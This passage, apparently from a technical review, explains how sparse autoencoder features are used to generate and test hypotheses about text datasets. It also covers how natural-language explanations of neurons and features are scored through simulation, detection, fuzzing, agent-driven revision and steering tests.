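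Movva and colleagues found that giving GPT-4o one list of texts sorted by activation, as Zhong and colleagues do, lowered F1 by 0.06. Using 10 example texts instead of 20 lowered it by 0.03, and using 50 was no better than using 20. Contrasting the texts with the highest activations with random ones gave a similar F1 but narrower descriptions.

### How much predictive power a description keeps

The lasso chooses features, but the final hypotheses are sentences, and a predictive feature with a bad description produces a useless hypothesis. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on this loss for a target variable between 0 and 1. Precision and recall here measure how well the hypothesis matches the feature's activations, and *S* is the size of the separation score, ignoring its sign:

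|*S*(hypothesis) − *S*(feature)| ≤ (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(share where the hypothesis is absent, share where the feature is inactive)

The proof is short if the hypothesis and the feature are equally common. Suppose each holds for a share *p* of the texts, and the hypothesis holds without the feature for a share *d* of all texts. Because the totals are equal, the feature holds without the hypothesis for another share *d*. Precision and recall are then both 1 − *d*/*p*.

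Let *u* be the average target value where only the hypothesis holds, and *v* the average where only the feature is active. Replacing the feature with the hypothesis swaps these two groups of texts. The average among the positive texts changes by (*d*/*p*)(*u* − *v*), and the average among the negative texts changes by (*d*/(1 − *p*))(*v* − *u*). The difference between the two averages therefore changes by

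(*u* − *v*)(*d*/*p* + *d*/(1 − *p*)) = (*u* − *v*) × (*d*/*p*) / (1 − *p*)

*u* and *v* both lie between 0 and 1, so they differ by at most 1. Since *d*/*p* is 1 − precision, the change is at most (1 − precision)/(1 − *p*), which is the bound. Ignoring the signs of the two separation scores cannot move them further apart, so the bound still holds. When the hypothesis and the feature aren't equally common, precision and recall differ, and the lower of the two determines the bound.

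In practice the guarantee is weak. Suppose a feature is active on 10% of texts and has a separation of 0.30, and its description has a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.80. The description then holds for 9.4% of texts, so the denominator is 0.90 and the bound is 0.20/0.90 = 0.22. The description's separation is therefore only guaranteed to be at least 0.30 − 0.22 = 0.08. If the feature's separation were 0.15, the same precision and recall would not guarantee a positive separation.

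The worst case is also unlikely, because it requires the texts where the feature and its description disagree to have the most misleading target values. If the disagreements are unrelated to the target once we know whether the feature is active, the description's separation in this example is 0.25. The bound mainly gives a reason to expect that better descriptions will predict the target better.

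An experiment on restaurant reviews supports that expectation. Movva and colleagues generated ten descriptions for each of 20 features and compared the descriptions with the highest and lowest F1. The median F1 was 0.79 for the best descriptions and 0.53 for the worst. Together, the best descriptions explained 76% of the variation in ratings on held-out reviews, and the worst explained 61%. The better description was more predictive for 17 of the 20 features. For one feature, "mentions disputes or issues related to billing or refunds" explained 10% of the variation, while a vaguer description about management responding to complaints explained 0.3%.

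The F1 used to choose descriptions differs from the fidelity in the bound, however, because the 200 test texts all activate the feature to some degree. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 of 10,000 texts, and its description fits 800 of those and 3% of the other 9,000. The 270 false matches lower the precision to 0.75, but none of them could appear in the F1 test. To apply the bound, an analyst has to measure precision and recall on a random sample of all the texts.

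### Recovering known topics

Movva and colleagues first tested HypotheSAEs on datasets where the correct hypotheses were known. They took about 12,000 Wikipedia articles and set the target variable to 1 for articles in any of the five most common categories, such as episodes of *The Simpsons* or Atlantic storms. A perfect method would return those five categories as its hypotheses. They repeated the test with the 15 most common categories, and with five topics in a set of about 21,000 summaries of US congressional bills.

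The comparison includes three other methods. BERTopic is a topic model that groups embeddings into clusters, which a language model then names. NLParam is the 2024 method of Zhong and colleagues, and HypoGeniC proposes new hypotheses from wrongly predicted examples. The table gives the average F1 between the labels from each hypothesis and the true membership of the matching topic.

| Method | Wikipedia, 5 topics | Wikipedia, 15 topics | Bills, 5 topics |
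|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| BERTopic | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| NLParam | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| HypoGeniC | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.25 |

HypotheSAEs identified the *Simpsons* category with an F1 of 0.92. Its hypothesis for roads, "is about a New York State Route", was too narrow for a category covering the whole north-eastern United States. Its hypothesis for battles was too broad because it left out the category's start date of 1800. BERTopic performed nearly as well and matched the wording of the bill topics better.

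This test suits methods that sort texts by subject. Each positive article belongs to one of five unrelated categories, and the articles have nothing else in common, so a proposer that reads a handful of them may see one about a storm, one about a battle and one about a cartoon. We therefore can't infer from the large gap between HypotheSAEs and HypoGeniC how the two compare on a question such as what makes a headline popular. The researchers also adjusted which texts GPT-4o read so that the Wikipedia descriptions would be about as specific as the reference topics. They argued reasonably that the right level of detail depends on the user, but the adjustment gave HypotheSAEs some help in a test of recovering those topics.

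### Headlines, restaurants and Congress

On real data, Movva and colleagues counted how many of each method's 20 hypotheses were significant in a joint regression on held-out texts. The numbers in brackets measure how well all 20 hypotheses together predict the outcome, using AUC for headlines and Congress and R² for restaurants. The last two columns cover generating the Congress hypotheses, at January 2025 prices.

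| Method | Headlines | Restaurants | Congress | Total of 60 | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 (0.69) | 15 (0.76) | 15 (0.70) | 45 | 18 minutes | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 5 (0.66) | 11 (0.58) | 8 (0.65) | 24 | 15 hours | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 (0.62) | 12 (0.65) | 10 (0.64) | 23 | 3 minutes | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 (0.65) | 12 (0.78) | 5 (0.68) | 20 | 10 hours | $11.02 |

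HypotheSAEs is cheap because the language model labels few texts. Testing three candidate descriptions for each of 20 features on 200 texts each requires 12,000 labels, however large the dataset is. NLParam and HypoGeniC label training texts with their candidates, so their cost grows with the data. Running either on all 200,000 restaurant reviews would have cost more than $500 and taken over three days. On the Congress dataset, skipping the choice among candidates reduced the cost of HypotheSAEs to $0.15 and produced 14 significant hypotheses instead of 15. Choosing among candidates helps when some are bad, but on this dataset the first description was usually good enough.

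HypoGeniC predicted restaurant ratings slightly better, but hypotheses such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience" nearly restate the rating. The features led to hypotheses about more specific complaints, including food poisoning, dishonest business practices and restaurant policies. Fitting directions straight to the target, as NLParam does, can produce hypotheses that are too general. Its hypotheses for Congress include "addresses a critical national issue" and "expresses strong support or opposition", which would fit many speeches from either party.

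Economists had earlier compiled 300 short phrases that distinguish Republican from Democratic speeches in the same data. Counts of these phrases predicted a speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61, and adding 33 significant hypotheses from a longer run of HypotheSAEs raised it to 0.74. After accounting for the phrases, 28 of the 33 hypotheses remained significant. The hypotheses are also easier to interpret than the phrases. For example, "oil companies" is a Democratic phrase, but readers can't tell from the phrase alone whether Democrats were praising or attacking the companies. The matching hypothesis is that the speaker criticises them.

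The headline comparison used five hypotheses that other researchers had generated with a language model and checked with human annotators. Those five had an AUC of 0.59. Adding the 15 from HypotheSAEs raised it to 0.70, and all 15 stayed significant. This is good evidence that the features captured something the earlier set had missed, although having 15 more hypotheses is an obvious advantage.

Movva and colleagues also looked at where predictive information gets lost between the embeddings and the final sentences. On headlines, the biggest loss came from replacing embeddings with SAE features, which lowered AUC by 0.08. A larger network didn't help, perhaps because there were only about 14,000 headlines to train on. On restaurant reviews, the main loss came from turning features into sentences. On Congress, it came from keeping only 20 of the 4,096 features. Putting those 20 into words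 lost nothing, so a longer list of hypotheses would probably have predicted better there.

### Was the comparison fair?

The researchers gave NLParam and HypoGeniC at most 20,000 training examples, while HypotheSAEs used 114,000 excerpts from Congress and 200,000 restaurant reviews. Even so, the cap allowed the other methods far more examples than their creators had used, and up to 50 times the cost and running time of HypotheSAEs. The cap can't explain HypotheSAEs' biggest lead, which was on headlines, because all the methods had the full 8,800 headline pairs.

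A more serious difference is that HypoGeniC wrote its hypotheses with its default model, GPT-4o-mini, while HypotheSAEs, BERTopic and NLParam used the stronger GPT-4o. HypoGeniC was the only method compared that relies on prompting alone, so some of its deficit may come from the weaker model rather than from prompting. The researchers also tuned the SAE sizes for each dataset but left most settings of NLParam and HypoGeniC at their defaults.

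HypotheSAEs also used GPT-4o-mini's labels both to choose which candidate descriptions to keep and to run the final test on held-out texts, so the same misreadings could affect both steps. This doesn't obviously favour HypotheSAEs over NLParam and HypoGeniC, which also use GPT-4o-mini's labels to select hypotheses. But the 45 significant hypotheses are significant only as GPT-4o-mini interpreted them, and people might label the texts differently.

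The count of 45 also overstates how varied the hypotheses are. Of the 15 significant restaurant hypotheses, six are about poor service or staff behaviour, including "criticizes the behavior or attitude of staff" and "mentions rude or aggressive behavior from restaurant staff". With 10,000 held-out reviews, near-duplicates can each be significant in the joint regression.

The fairest comparison in the study is probably between HypotheSAEs and NLParam on headlines, because both methods had the same embeddings, the same proposer and all the data. HypotheSAEs found 15 significant hypotheses, while NLParam found 5. This result is a good argument for learning features before looking at the target, but it is less informative about prompting because NLParam also fits directions to the data.

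In *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, Xu, Liu and Ai (2026) compared prompting with SAE features more directly, using GPT-4.1 as the proposer for both. They built pairs of corpora from summaries of congressional bills. The two corpora in a pair covered the same six topics but differed in subtopic. For example, one might have health bills about mental illness and the other health bills about the drug industry. Three of the topics were in social policy, and the task was to find the subtopic differences in those three.

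When the two corpora had equal shares of social policy, the features did better than prompting on similarity of meaning, but not clearly on F1. A language model rated how close each hypothesis came in meaning to the planted answer, from 0 to 1. Features chosen with the lasso averaged 0.56 and prompting averaged 0.32. On F1, the lasso scored 0.39 and prompting 0.33, or 0.41 when the prompt also included each text's topic. For comparison, the model's descriptions of a random split of the texts scored 0.28 on meaning and 0.25 on F1. The features therefore seem to help, but by much less than the Wikipedia results suggest.

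### Differences within a group

Xu and colleagues focused mainly on a harder problem, where the difference a researcher cares about exists only within some groups of texts. In congressional speeches, for instance, the strongest Republican signal HypotheSAEs found was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", with a separation of 0.30. Republicans did more of the procedural talking, probably because they controlled Congress at the time. A political scientist would rather know how the parties differ when they discuss policy.

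This is easy to handle with features because they exist before the selection step, so the analyst only has to change the regression. For example, the analyst can subtract each group's average from the feature activations and the target variable. A feature then counts as predictive only if it separates the two parties' speeches within the policy or procedural group. Xu and colleagues also gave texts from rare groups more weight so that each group contributed equally.

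They tested this by making the social-policy bills rarer in one of the two corpora. At the most extreme setting, the ordinary lasso had an F1 of 0.23, the same as describing random texts, and prompting fell to 0.09. The adjusted lasso kept an F1 of 0.53. A language model given 20 texts taken directly from the two sides of each planted difference reached 0.68, roughly the best any selection method could do. The low scores of ordinary prompting and the ordinary lasso aren't really failures, since both are meant to find overall differences, and the biggest one was that one corpus had more social policy.

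Subtracting averages fails if a difference changes direction between groups. In another test, five subtopics belonged to the first corpus before 2011 and to the second afterwards, so the overall difference was zero. Xu and colleagues gave each feature an additional weight that applied only to the earlier period. This raised F1 to 0.58, compared with 0.36 for the ordinary lasso and 0.34 for the version that subtracts averages. But the extra weights didn't help in the test with rare groups, so the analyst has to judge beforehand whether a reversal is plausible.

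The evidence from real data is limited. Four scholars, two for congressional speeches and two for transcripts of maths lessons, rated how helpful each hypothesis was from 1 to 5. Hypotheses that only the adjusted method found averaged 3.10, compared with 2.50 for those that only the ordinary lasso found. Each average covers five hypotheses. The adjustment also works only for groups that the researcher thought to specify.

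### Finding concepts and detecting them

SAEs had a poor reputation in 2025 because they had done poorly on other tasks. Peng and colleagues, who also developed HypotheSAEs, describe two large evaluations. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) assembled 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used SAE features of the language model Gemma did no better than those that used Gemma's internal activations directly. Wu and colleagues (2025) tested how well different methods detect 500 concepts and found that four simpler methods, including logistic regression and plain prompting, beat the SAE. Prompting and fine-tuning also worked better than the SAE for making a model mention a given concept. After results like these, a research team at Google DeepMind announced that it would give SAEs a lower priority.

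Peng and colleagues accept these findings but argue that they all concern a different kind of task, in which the researcher names the concept at the start. The goal of hypothesis generation is to find the concept. It can be a familiar one, like surprise, as long as the researcher didn't already know that it predicts clicks.

Peng and colleagues give two reasons why an SAE could be bad at detecting known concepts but good at finding unknown ones. An SAE loses some information when it compresses the model's activations, which puts a classifier that uses its features at a disadvantage. But someone searching for an unknown concept has far too many possible concepts to test, and an SAE reduces them to a list of a few thousand that is specific enough to be useful. The researchers also report that describing the embeddings' own dimensions, without an SAE, gave worse hypotheses.

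Errors also matter less when a feature is used to search for hypotheses than when it is used as a detector. A feature for "surprise" that misses a third of the surprising headlines is a bad detector, but it can still lead a language model to write "mentions being surprised". The annotator can then label every headline without using the feature again.

This argument is convincing about errors in individual features, but it doesn't cover concepts that have no feature, and on headlines the SAE had already lost a noticeable amount of predictive information. The distinction also rests on only a few positive results, and the main one is the team's own. Peng and colleagues acknowledge two other objections. Some researchers think the most important problems, such as controlling a model's behaviour, involve known concepts, which would make success at discovery matter less. Others think the division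 is too sharp, because newer methods have made SAEs more competitive at tasks with known concepts.

One recent result supports the second objection. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained classifiers to tell AI-generated text from human writing. They kept only the SAE features whose descriptions predicted their activations with a correlation of at least 0.7, so that a person could check the reasons for each decision. A fine-tuned Gemma model did better on texts like those in its training data, with an AUC of 0.998 against 0.969 for the restricted classifier that did best on unfamiliar texts. On the official test set, which differed from the training data, Gemma's AUC fell to 0.856, while that classifier's was 0.953. Discarding the badly described features had lowered the classifier's AUC by less than 0.01. The SAE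 features did better on unfamiliar texts even though the category was known in advance, but they were compared with a fine-tuned model, not with a simple classifier on Gemma's original activations.

### Testing ten thousand concepts at once

HypotheSAEs needs thousands of texts to train its SAE, but many studies have only a few hundred. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) uses an SAE that other researchers already trained on a language model's internal activations. The language model reads each text, and a concept counts as present if its feature activates on any token. In an experiment with open-ended survey answers, this gives a table of zeros and ones with one row per participant and about 10,000 columns, one per concept. For each concept, Carlson compares the share of ones in the treatment group with the share in the control group. The difference is the concept's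 validity, computed from feature activations instead of annotators' labels.

Testing 10,000 concepts at the usual 5% level can produce mostly false discoveries. In Carlson's example, the treatment affects 100 of the concepts. Even if the tests detect all 100, about 495 of the other 9,900 will also appear significant by chance, so 83% of the 595 discoveries will be false.

A Bonferroni correction would solve this but miss many real effects. Carlson instead limits the chance of making *k* or more false discoveries, where the researcher picks a small *k*, such as 5. If the concepts were independent, a Bonferroni correction for 10,000 tests would require a *z* of about 4.6, while allowing up to four false discoveries lowers the requirement to about 3.7. The airline fee hypothesis, with a *z* of 3.9 from 200 reviews per airline, would meet only the lower threshold.

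Real concepts overlap in complicated ways, so the method estimates the threshold from the data. It multiplies each text's deviations from the average by a random number, adds up the results for each concept, and records the *k*-th largest total. The threshold is the value that this total exceeds in only 5% of repetitions. Because a text's random number applies to all 10,000 of its concepts, the simulation preserves the correlations between them. Carlson proves that this works even when there are far more concepts than texts, provided *k* is small. To check whether *k* is small enough, he suggests randomly assigning participants to fake treatment groups and running the whole procedure. Any discoveries must be false, and many more than *k* of them would be a warning that *k* may be too large.

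Unlike Movva and colleagues, Carlson doesn't first narrow the features to those that predict the outcome. Such a filter could discard a concept that the treatment strongly affects but that is too rare to help predict who received it. It would also give researchers another choice they could adjust until they got the result they wanted. However, testing every feature requires the stricter threshold.

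Researchers still have to choose which SAE to use. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) notes that SAEs trained with different random starting points or settings often learn different features. But Carlson argues that features are similar enough across SAEs that trying several to get a desired result is unlikely to work, and that researchers can specify their SAE in advance anyway. Repeating the analysis with a second SAE takes little time, since Carlson's examples each took about an hour on one rented processor. A finding that appears with both SAEs is less likely to be an accident of training.

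A language model describes the significant features only after the tests, based on the ten texts that activate each one most strongly. In a separate prompt, a language model then uses the description to predict whether the feature activates on held-out texts. The description's score is the share of correct predictions.

The statistical guarantee therefore covers the features, not their descriptions. Suppose a language model describes a feature as "discussion of politics", but the feature also responds to something else. A treatment may then increase the feature's activation without changing the number of answers that discuss politics. Movva and colleagues avoid this problem by labelling held-out texts according to the description and testing those labels. A researcher using Carlson's method could do the same for the few discoveries that matter, with texts not used to find or describe them.

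## How are single neurons and features explained and scored?

Carlson's tests can show that a treatment changes a feature, but not that the feature's description is right. Researchers in this area usually call the description an explanation. They check it by having an annotator use it to predict whether the feature is active in held-out passages.

### How a feature divides text into two sets

Activations are numbers, so testing a yes-or-no explanation requires deciding how large an activation must be to count as active. This is easy for SAE features, which are exactly zero on most text, and researchers usually count anything above zero. Neurons in current language models are rarely exactly zero, so they need a threshold, and a high threshold tends to make a neuron look simpler. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire describes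 a neuron that activates strongly on text about the *Titanic* and weakly on stories of other voyages and on steam engines. "Mentions the *Titanic*" is a good explanation with a high threshold, but with a low one it misses the text about other voyages and steam engines. Any yes-or-no threshold also discards the difference between weak and strong activations, so *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), which studies vision models, predicts the activation itself.

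The length of the passages matters too. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran the language model Gemma 2 9B on 10 million tokens of web text, split into passages of 256 tokens. In SAEs with 131,000 features per layer, an average of 15% of the features never activated, compared with 5% when the passages were 1,024 tokens long. Their proposer read passages of only 32 tokens, so it would probably misdescribe a feature that responds to something a page earlier.

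The proposer can't read every passage that activates a feature. Paulo and colleagues gave it 40 per feature, with the active tokens marked. These could be the 40 with the strongest activations or a sample from the whole range, and the choice affects both the explanation and its score.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

The oldest of the standard tests comes from OpenAI. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 read passages together with a neuron's activations and write a short explanation. In a separate step, simulation, a model receives only the explanation and a passage, and predicts how strongly the neuron activates on each token, typically on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the true activations *a* and the simulated ones *s*:

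score = Σ(*a* − *ā*)(*s* − *s̄*) / √(Σ(*a* − *ā*)² × Σ(*s* − *s̄*)²)

where *ā* and *s̄* are the averages over all tokens. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall in proportion to the real activations, and 0 means that they are no better than a constant guess. OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an early language model. Just over 1,000 of them, about a third of a percent, scored 0.8 or more, and the vast majority scored poorly.

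Paulo and colleagues argue that scoring explanations of SAE features doesn't require such detailed predictions. A typical feature is active in fewer than one passage in 10,000, so most of the variation in its activation is between zero and nonzero values. They propose tests with yes-or-no answers instead. In detection, the annotator judges whether a whole passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones that activate the feature.

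| Test | Annotator's input | Annotator's output | Score | Cost for 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Explanation and passages | A number for each token | Correlation with true activations | $3,600 or $18,700 |
| Detection | Explanation and passages | 1 or 0 for each passage | Accuracy or AUC | $588 |
| Fuzzing | Explanation and passages with marked tokens | 1 or 0 for each set of marks | Accuracy or AUC | $676 |

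The costs are for 100 passages per feature with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, at 2024 prices. The cheaper form of simulation gets all its predictions from one pass over the prompt, while the other predicts one token at a time. The cheaper form needs the model's probabilities for the tokens in the prompt, which companies selling access to the best closed models don't provide. The difference in cost between simulation and the other two methods, detection and fuzzing, may be larger than these figures show, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher simulation scores than Llama but similar detection and fuzzing scores. Simulation with Claude, one token at a time, would cost $219,100.

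A feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't" can show how the tests differ. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, uses this example to illustrate bad explanations. Suppose the feature's activation is 8 on the "stop" in "Please don't stop now", 6 on the "stop" in "It won't stop raining", and zero on every other word. For simplicity, each word counts as one token.

Given the explanation "the word 'stop'", a simulating annotator would predict 10 for "stop" in both passages and 0 elsewhere. The correlation over the eight tokens is 0.99. In detection, the annotator also reads two inactive passages, "The soup was cold" and "Our train left early", and gets all four right. In fuzzing, it accepts "don't «stop»" and "won't «stop»", and rejects two wrongly marked versions, "«don't» stop" and "stop «raining»". The explanation therefore gets a perfect score in both detection and fuzzing,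 even though it leaves out half of the pattern.

The table compares it with three other explanations. In the near-miss column, "We stop at noon" and "They won't eat meat" replace the two unrelated passages. Detection and fuzzing scores are balanced accuracies.

| Explanation | Simulation | Detection, unrelated passages | Detection, near misses | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
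| "the word 'stop'" | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| "'stop' after 'don't'" | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| "the words 'don't' and 'won't'" | −0.33 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The last explanation picks out the right passages for the wrong reason. Detection with unrelated passages can't reveal this because the annotator never has to say which word matters, but fuzzing and simulation both do. By contrast, an explanation that names the right token but ignores its context, like "the word 'stop'", can score higher on fuzzing than on detection. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one test.

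They also had people rate how well 81 explanations fitted passages that activate the feature. The rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. With only 81 explanations, these differences could be due to chance, but fuzzing and detection seem to be at least about as good as simulation, and they are cheaper. An even cheaper method compares the explanation's embedding with each passage's. It would cost about $50 for 100,000 features, but its correlation with the human ratings was only 0.32.

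Scores from different papers may not be comparable even when the tests have the same name. For example, the simulation test in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) prompts for one number per text, not one per token.

### Too narrow or too broad

In the example, the activation is stronger after "don't" than after "won't". If that holds generally, the passages with the strongest activations will all contain "don't stop", and a proposer shown only those passages will write "'stop' after 'don't'". This explanation is too narrow, but a test that also uses only the strongest passages will give it a perfect score. If "don't" accounts for 60% of all active passages, the explanation would match only 60% of the active passages in a sample from the whole range, and its balanced accuracy would fall from 1.00 to 0.80.

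Paulo and colleagues found this pattern when they tested explanations of more than 500 features. Each test used 100 inactive passages and 100 active ones, ten from each tenth of the activation range. Explanations written from only the strongest passages produced fewer false positives but missed more of the active passages, especially the weakly active ones, and were less accurate overall than explanations written from the whole range. Testing on the strongest passages alone would have hidden this problem. But when the proposer was given examples from the whole range, it sometimes wrote an explanation too vague to be useful in order to cover them all.

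Random inactive passages cause the opposite error, because they rarely come close to fitting the explanation. Suppose the feature is active in one passage in 10,000 and the word "stop" appears in one in 500. Then 95% of the passages with "stop" don't activate the feature, so the explanation "the word 'stop'" has a precision of only 0.05 on ordinary text. But a sample of 100 random inactive passages has an 83% chance of not containing the word at all, and the explanation then scores 1.00 on detection.

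Simulation has the same weakness. Researchers usually run it on a mix of the strongest passages and random ones, so an overly narrow explanation can pass on the strongest passages and an overly broad one can pass on the random ones. EleutherAI also points out that simulation favours recall over precision. In the example, the broad explanation scored 0.99 and the narrow one 0.77 on the two active passages. Adding the two near misses brings both to about 0.78, while the correct explanation stays at 0.99.

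Sampling active passages from the whole range and adding near misses therefore addresses both errors. A near miss can be a real passage that fits a rival explanation, or one that a model writes for the purpose. Near misses are rare in ordinary text, so the resulting score doesn't estimate accuracy there, and it makes sense to report it separately from the score on random passages.

### Agents that test and revise explanations

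The near misses an annotator finds can also help improve the explanation. In 2023, OpenAI raised its simulation scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples, measuring the neuron's activations on them, and having GPT-4 revise the explanation.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, turned this into a loop run by a language-model agent. For each explanation, the agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls that should not, then runs them through the model. It scores the explanation on seven measures, including versions of detection and fuzzing, and revises it to improve the weakest scores. If several explanations with different meanings do about equally well, the agent reports all of them.

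Some of the revisions are clearly useful. For example, the original explanation of one feature in a Gemma 2 model was about expressions of knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. The agent found that the feature responds to informal French, which the original explanation did not mention.

The overall results are weaker than they look. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ranked each original explanation together with its revisions. A revision ranked first for 79% of 300 features with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, and for 83% of 60 features with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each original had up to four revisions, and if all five explanations were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by chance. With GPT-4o mini, a revision ranked first for only 64% of 1,600 features, so the original did better than chance. The agent had also used the same seven measures to guide its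 revisions as were used to rank them. A better test would compare the original with the final revision on new passages.

### Training a model to explain features

In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write better explanations from the start, instead of revising each one separately. This proposer is a copy of the language model under study, and it reads no passages. The researchers insert the feature's direction (the list of numbers that the feature adds to the model's internal vector) into the proposer's activations, and the proposer then puts this direction into words.

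The proposer first trains on existing explanations from Neuronpedia, a public library of features, and then writes several candidate explanations for each of a new set of features. Another model writes texts to fit each candidate, and the researchers run these texts through the model under study. A candidate's score is the highest activation that any of its texts produces. The highest-scoring candidate becomes the preferred answer, and the strongest candidate that scored clearly lower becomes the rejected one. Training on these pairs makes the proposer more likely to give answers like the preferred ones. The researchers ran two rounds of this process, using the improved proposer to write the candidates for the second.

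The table shows results for one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Generative accuracy measures how well a model can use the explanation to write texts that activate the feature. The input score measures how well the explanation describes the text that activates the feature, and the output score measures how well it describes the feature's effect on what Gemma writes.

| Source of explanations | Generative accuracy | Input score | Output score |
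|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-4o mini | 21.0 | 62.7 | 62.7 |
| Neuronpedia, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0 | 71.3 | 63.3 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-5 | 38.9 | 77.0 | 63.3 |
| SAEExplainer | 46.1 | 77.3 | 71.0 |

SAEExplainer had the highest generative accuracy on all six layers tested across three models. It also had the highest input score on five of the six layers, and the highest output score on five. Its lead in generative accuracy is expected because the training rewarded nearly the same thing, so the gains on the other two scores are better evidence that the explanations improved. In one Llama model, the first round of preference training raised the input score by 20 points and the output score by 5.

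Rewarding the highest activation does little to discourage narrow explanations. For the "stop" feature, texts written from "'stop' after 'don't'" would reach an activation of 8, as high as texts written from the correct explanation. Even "the word 'stop'" could get the same score if one of its texts contained "don't stop". In one real case, Neuronpedia's explanation was about web development and programming instructions, while SAEExplainer's named the programming language Dart and parts of its core library. A text written from Neuronpedia's explanation had an activation of 0, while one written from SAEExplainer's reached 135.5, above the highest activation in Neuronpedia's records, 80.6. SAEExplainer had clearly found something that activates the feature, but this comparison doesn't show how many of the feature's ordinary activations involve Dart.

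The method also takes more computation than prompting a model once, and He and colleagues have tried it only with a proposer built from the same model that it explains.

### What a feature does to the output

An explanation can perfectly predict when a feature activates without showing what the feature does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word should start with a capital letter, or it might count sentences. Both roles would produce the same activations, so researchers can't tell them apart by testing inputs alone. They have to change the neuron's activation and observe how the model's output changes.

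*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 neurons in two ways. The first test checked whether a neuron activated on all the texts that refer to the concept in its explanation, and on no others. The second intervened on the neurons to see whether the model used them to carry that concept. Even the explanations GPT-4 was most confident in had high error rates, and the neurons had little of the causal effect that the explanations implied.

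Paulo and colleagues developed a score for the opposite case, features that are easier to explain by their effects. The model writes a continuation of each prompt twice, once normally and once with the feature changed. A second language model then measures how much more probable the explanation is after reading the changed text:

score = average of [log *p*(explanation | changed text) − log *p*(explanation | normal text)]

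A large enough change can make any feature easy to explain, for example by making the model repeat one word endlessly. The researchers therefore compare features only when the changes shift the model's next-token probabilities by the same amount. One feature in a late layer of Gemma 2 9B made the model write words about reputation, although its explanation in terms of inputs had a detection score of only 0.6. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test, so a feature with a poor score on inputs may still have a simple explanation.

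A good input score doesn't guarantee a good output score. When He and colleagues tested layers at five depths of Gemma 2 9B, the input score stayed above 80% in the two deepest layers, but the output score fell to its lowest value in the deepest one.

Tan, He and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *SAEScientist-Bench*, which reverses the task. They gave agents a concept, such as Portuguese text, and had them find the best feature for it among the 131,072 in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. Before choosing, an agent could write up to 64 texts at a time and see which features they activated, as many times as it liked. The researchers tested ten agents on 20 concepts and compared their choices with features experts picked.

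On the input test, the agents came close to the experts. The test included unrelated texts and near misses, such as English texts about Portuguese. The best agent, Kimi K3, scored 92.9 out of 100 and the experts scored 98.9, which correspond to AUCs of about 0.96 and 0.99. To test outputs, the researchers steered the model by adding each feature's direction to its internal vector as it wrote. A judge model then rated how much of the concept appeared in the text, from 0 to 4. The two controls were normal writing and steering in a random direction. Compared with the stronger control, the best agent's features raised the rating by about 1.3 points and the experts' features raised it by 2.3.

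Tan and colleagues interpret this gap as a weakness in the agents' ability to find causes, but it is probably better evidence that the features that best detect a concept are often not the best at producing it. The agents could only measure activations, so they couldn't try steering before choosing a feature, while some of the experts' features came from a public list of features for steering. Tan and colleagues did find, though, that agents often misread their measurements.

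### Neurons or learned features?

Most of this work uses SAE features because single neurons often seem to mix several concepts. One neuron in a vision model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. This mixing led Anthropic (2023) to argue that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. Paulo and colleagues' tests supported this view. Explanations of SAE features scored well above explanations of neurons, even when they counted only the most active neurons on each token.

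Cammarata, who had started the OpenAI project, argued in October 2026 that the field had drawn the wrong conclusion. From early audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He puts the share of interpretable neurons in the 2023 project at about 1.7% by its most generous measure. He thinks most of the apparent mixtures are extensions of one idea, as when a neuron for "iy" comes to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". He calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the 90% depends on how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single thing.

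Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested explanations more directly in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They had agents run experiments on neurons in a newer Qwen model and describe them. An annotator using these descriptions could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would activate in a passage. The researchers also switched neurons off, which made the model's predictions worse, and replaced the missing activations with simulated ones. Where activations were strong, this undid 73% of the repairable damage. Finally, a model used the descriptions to write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

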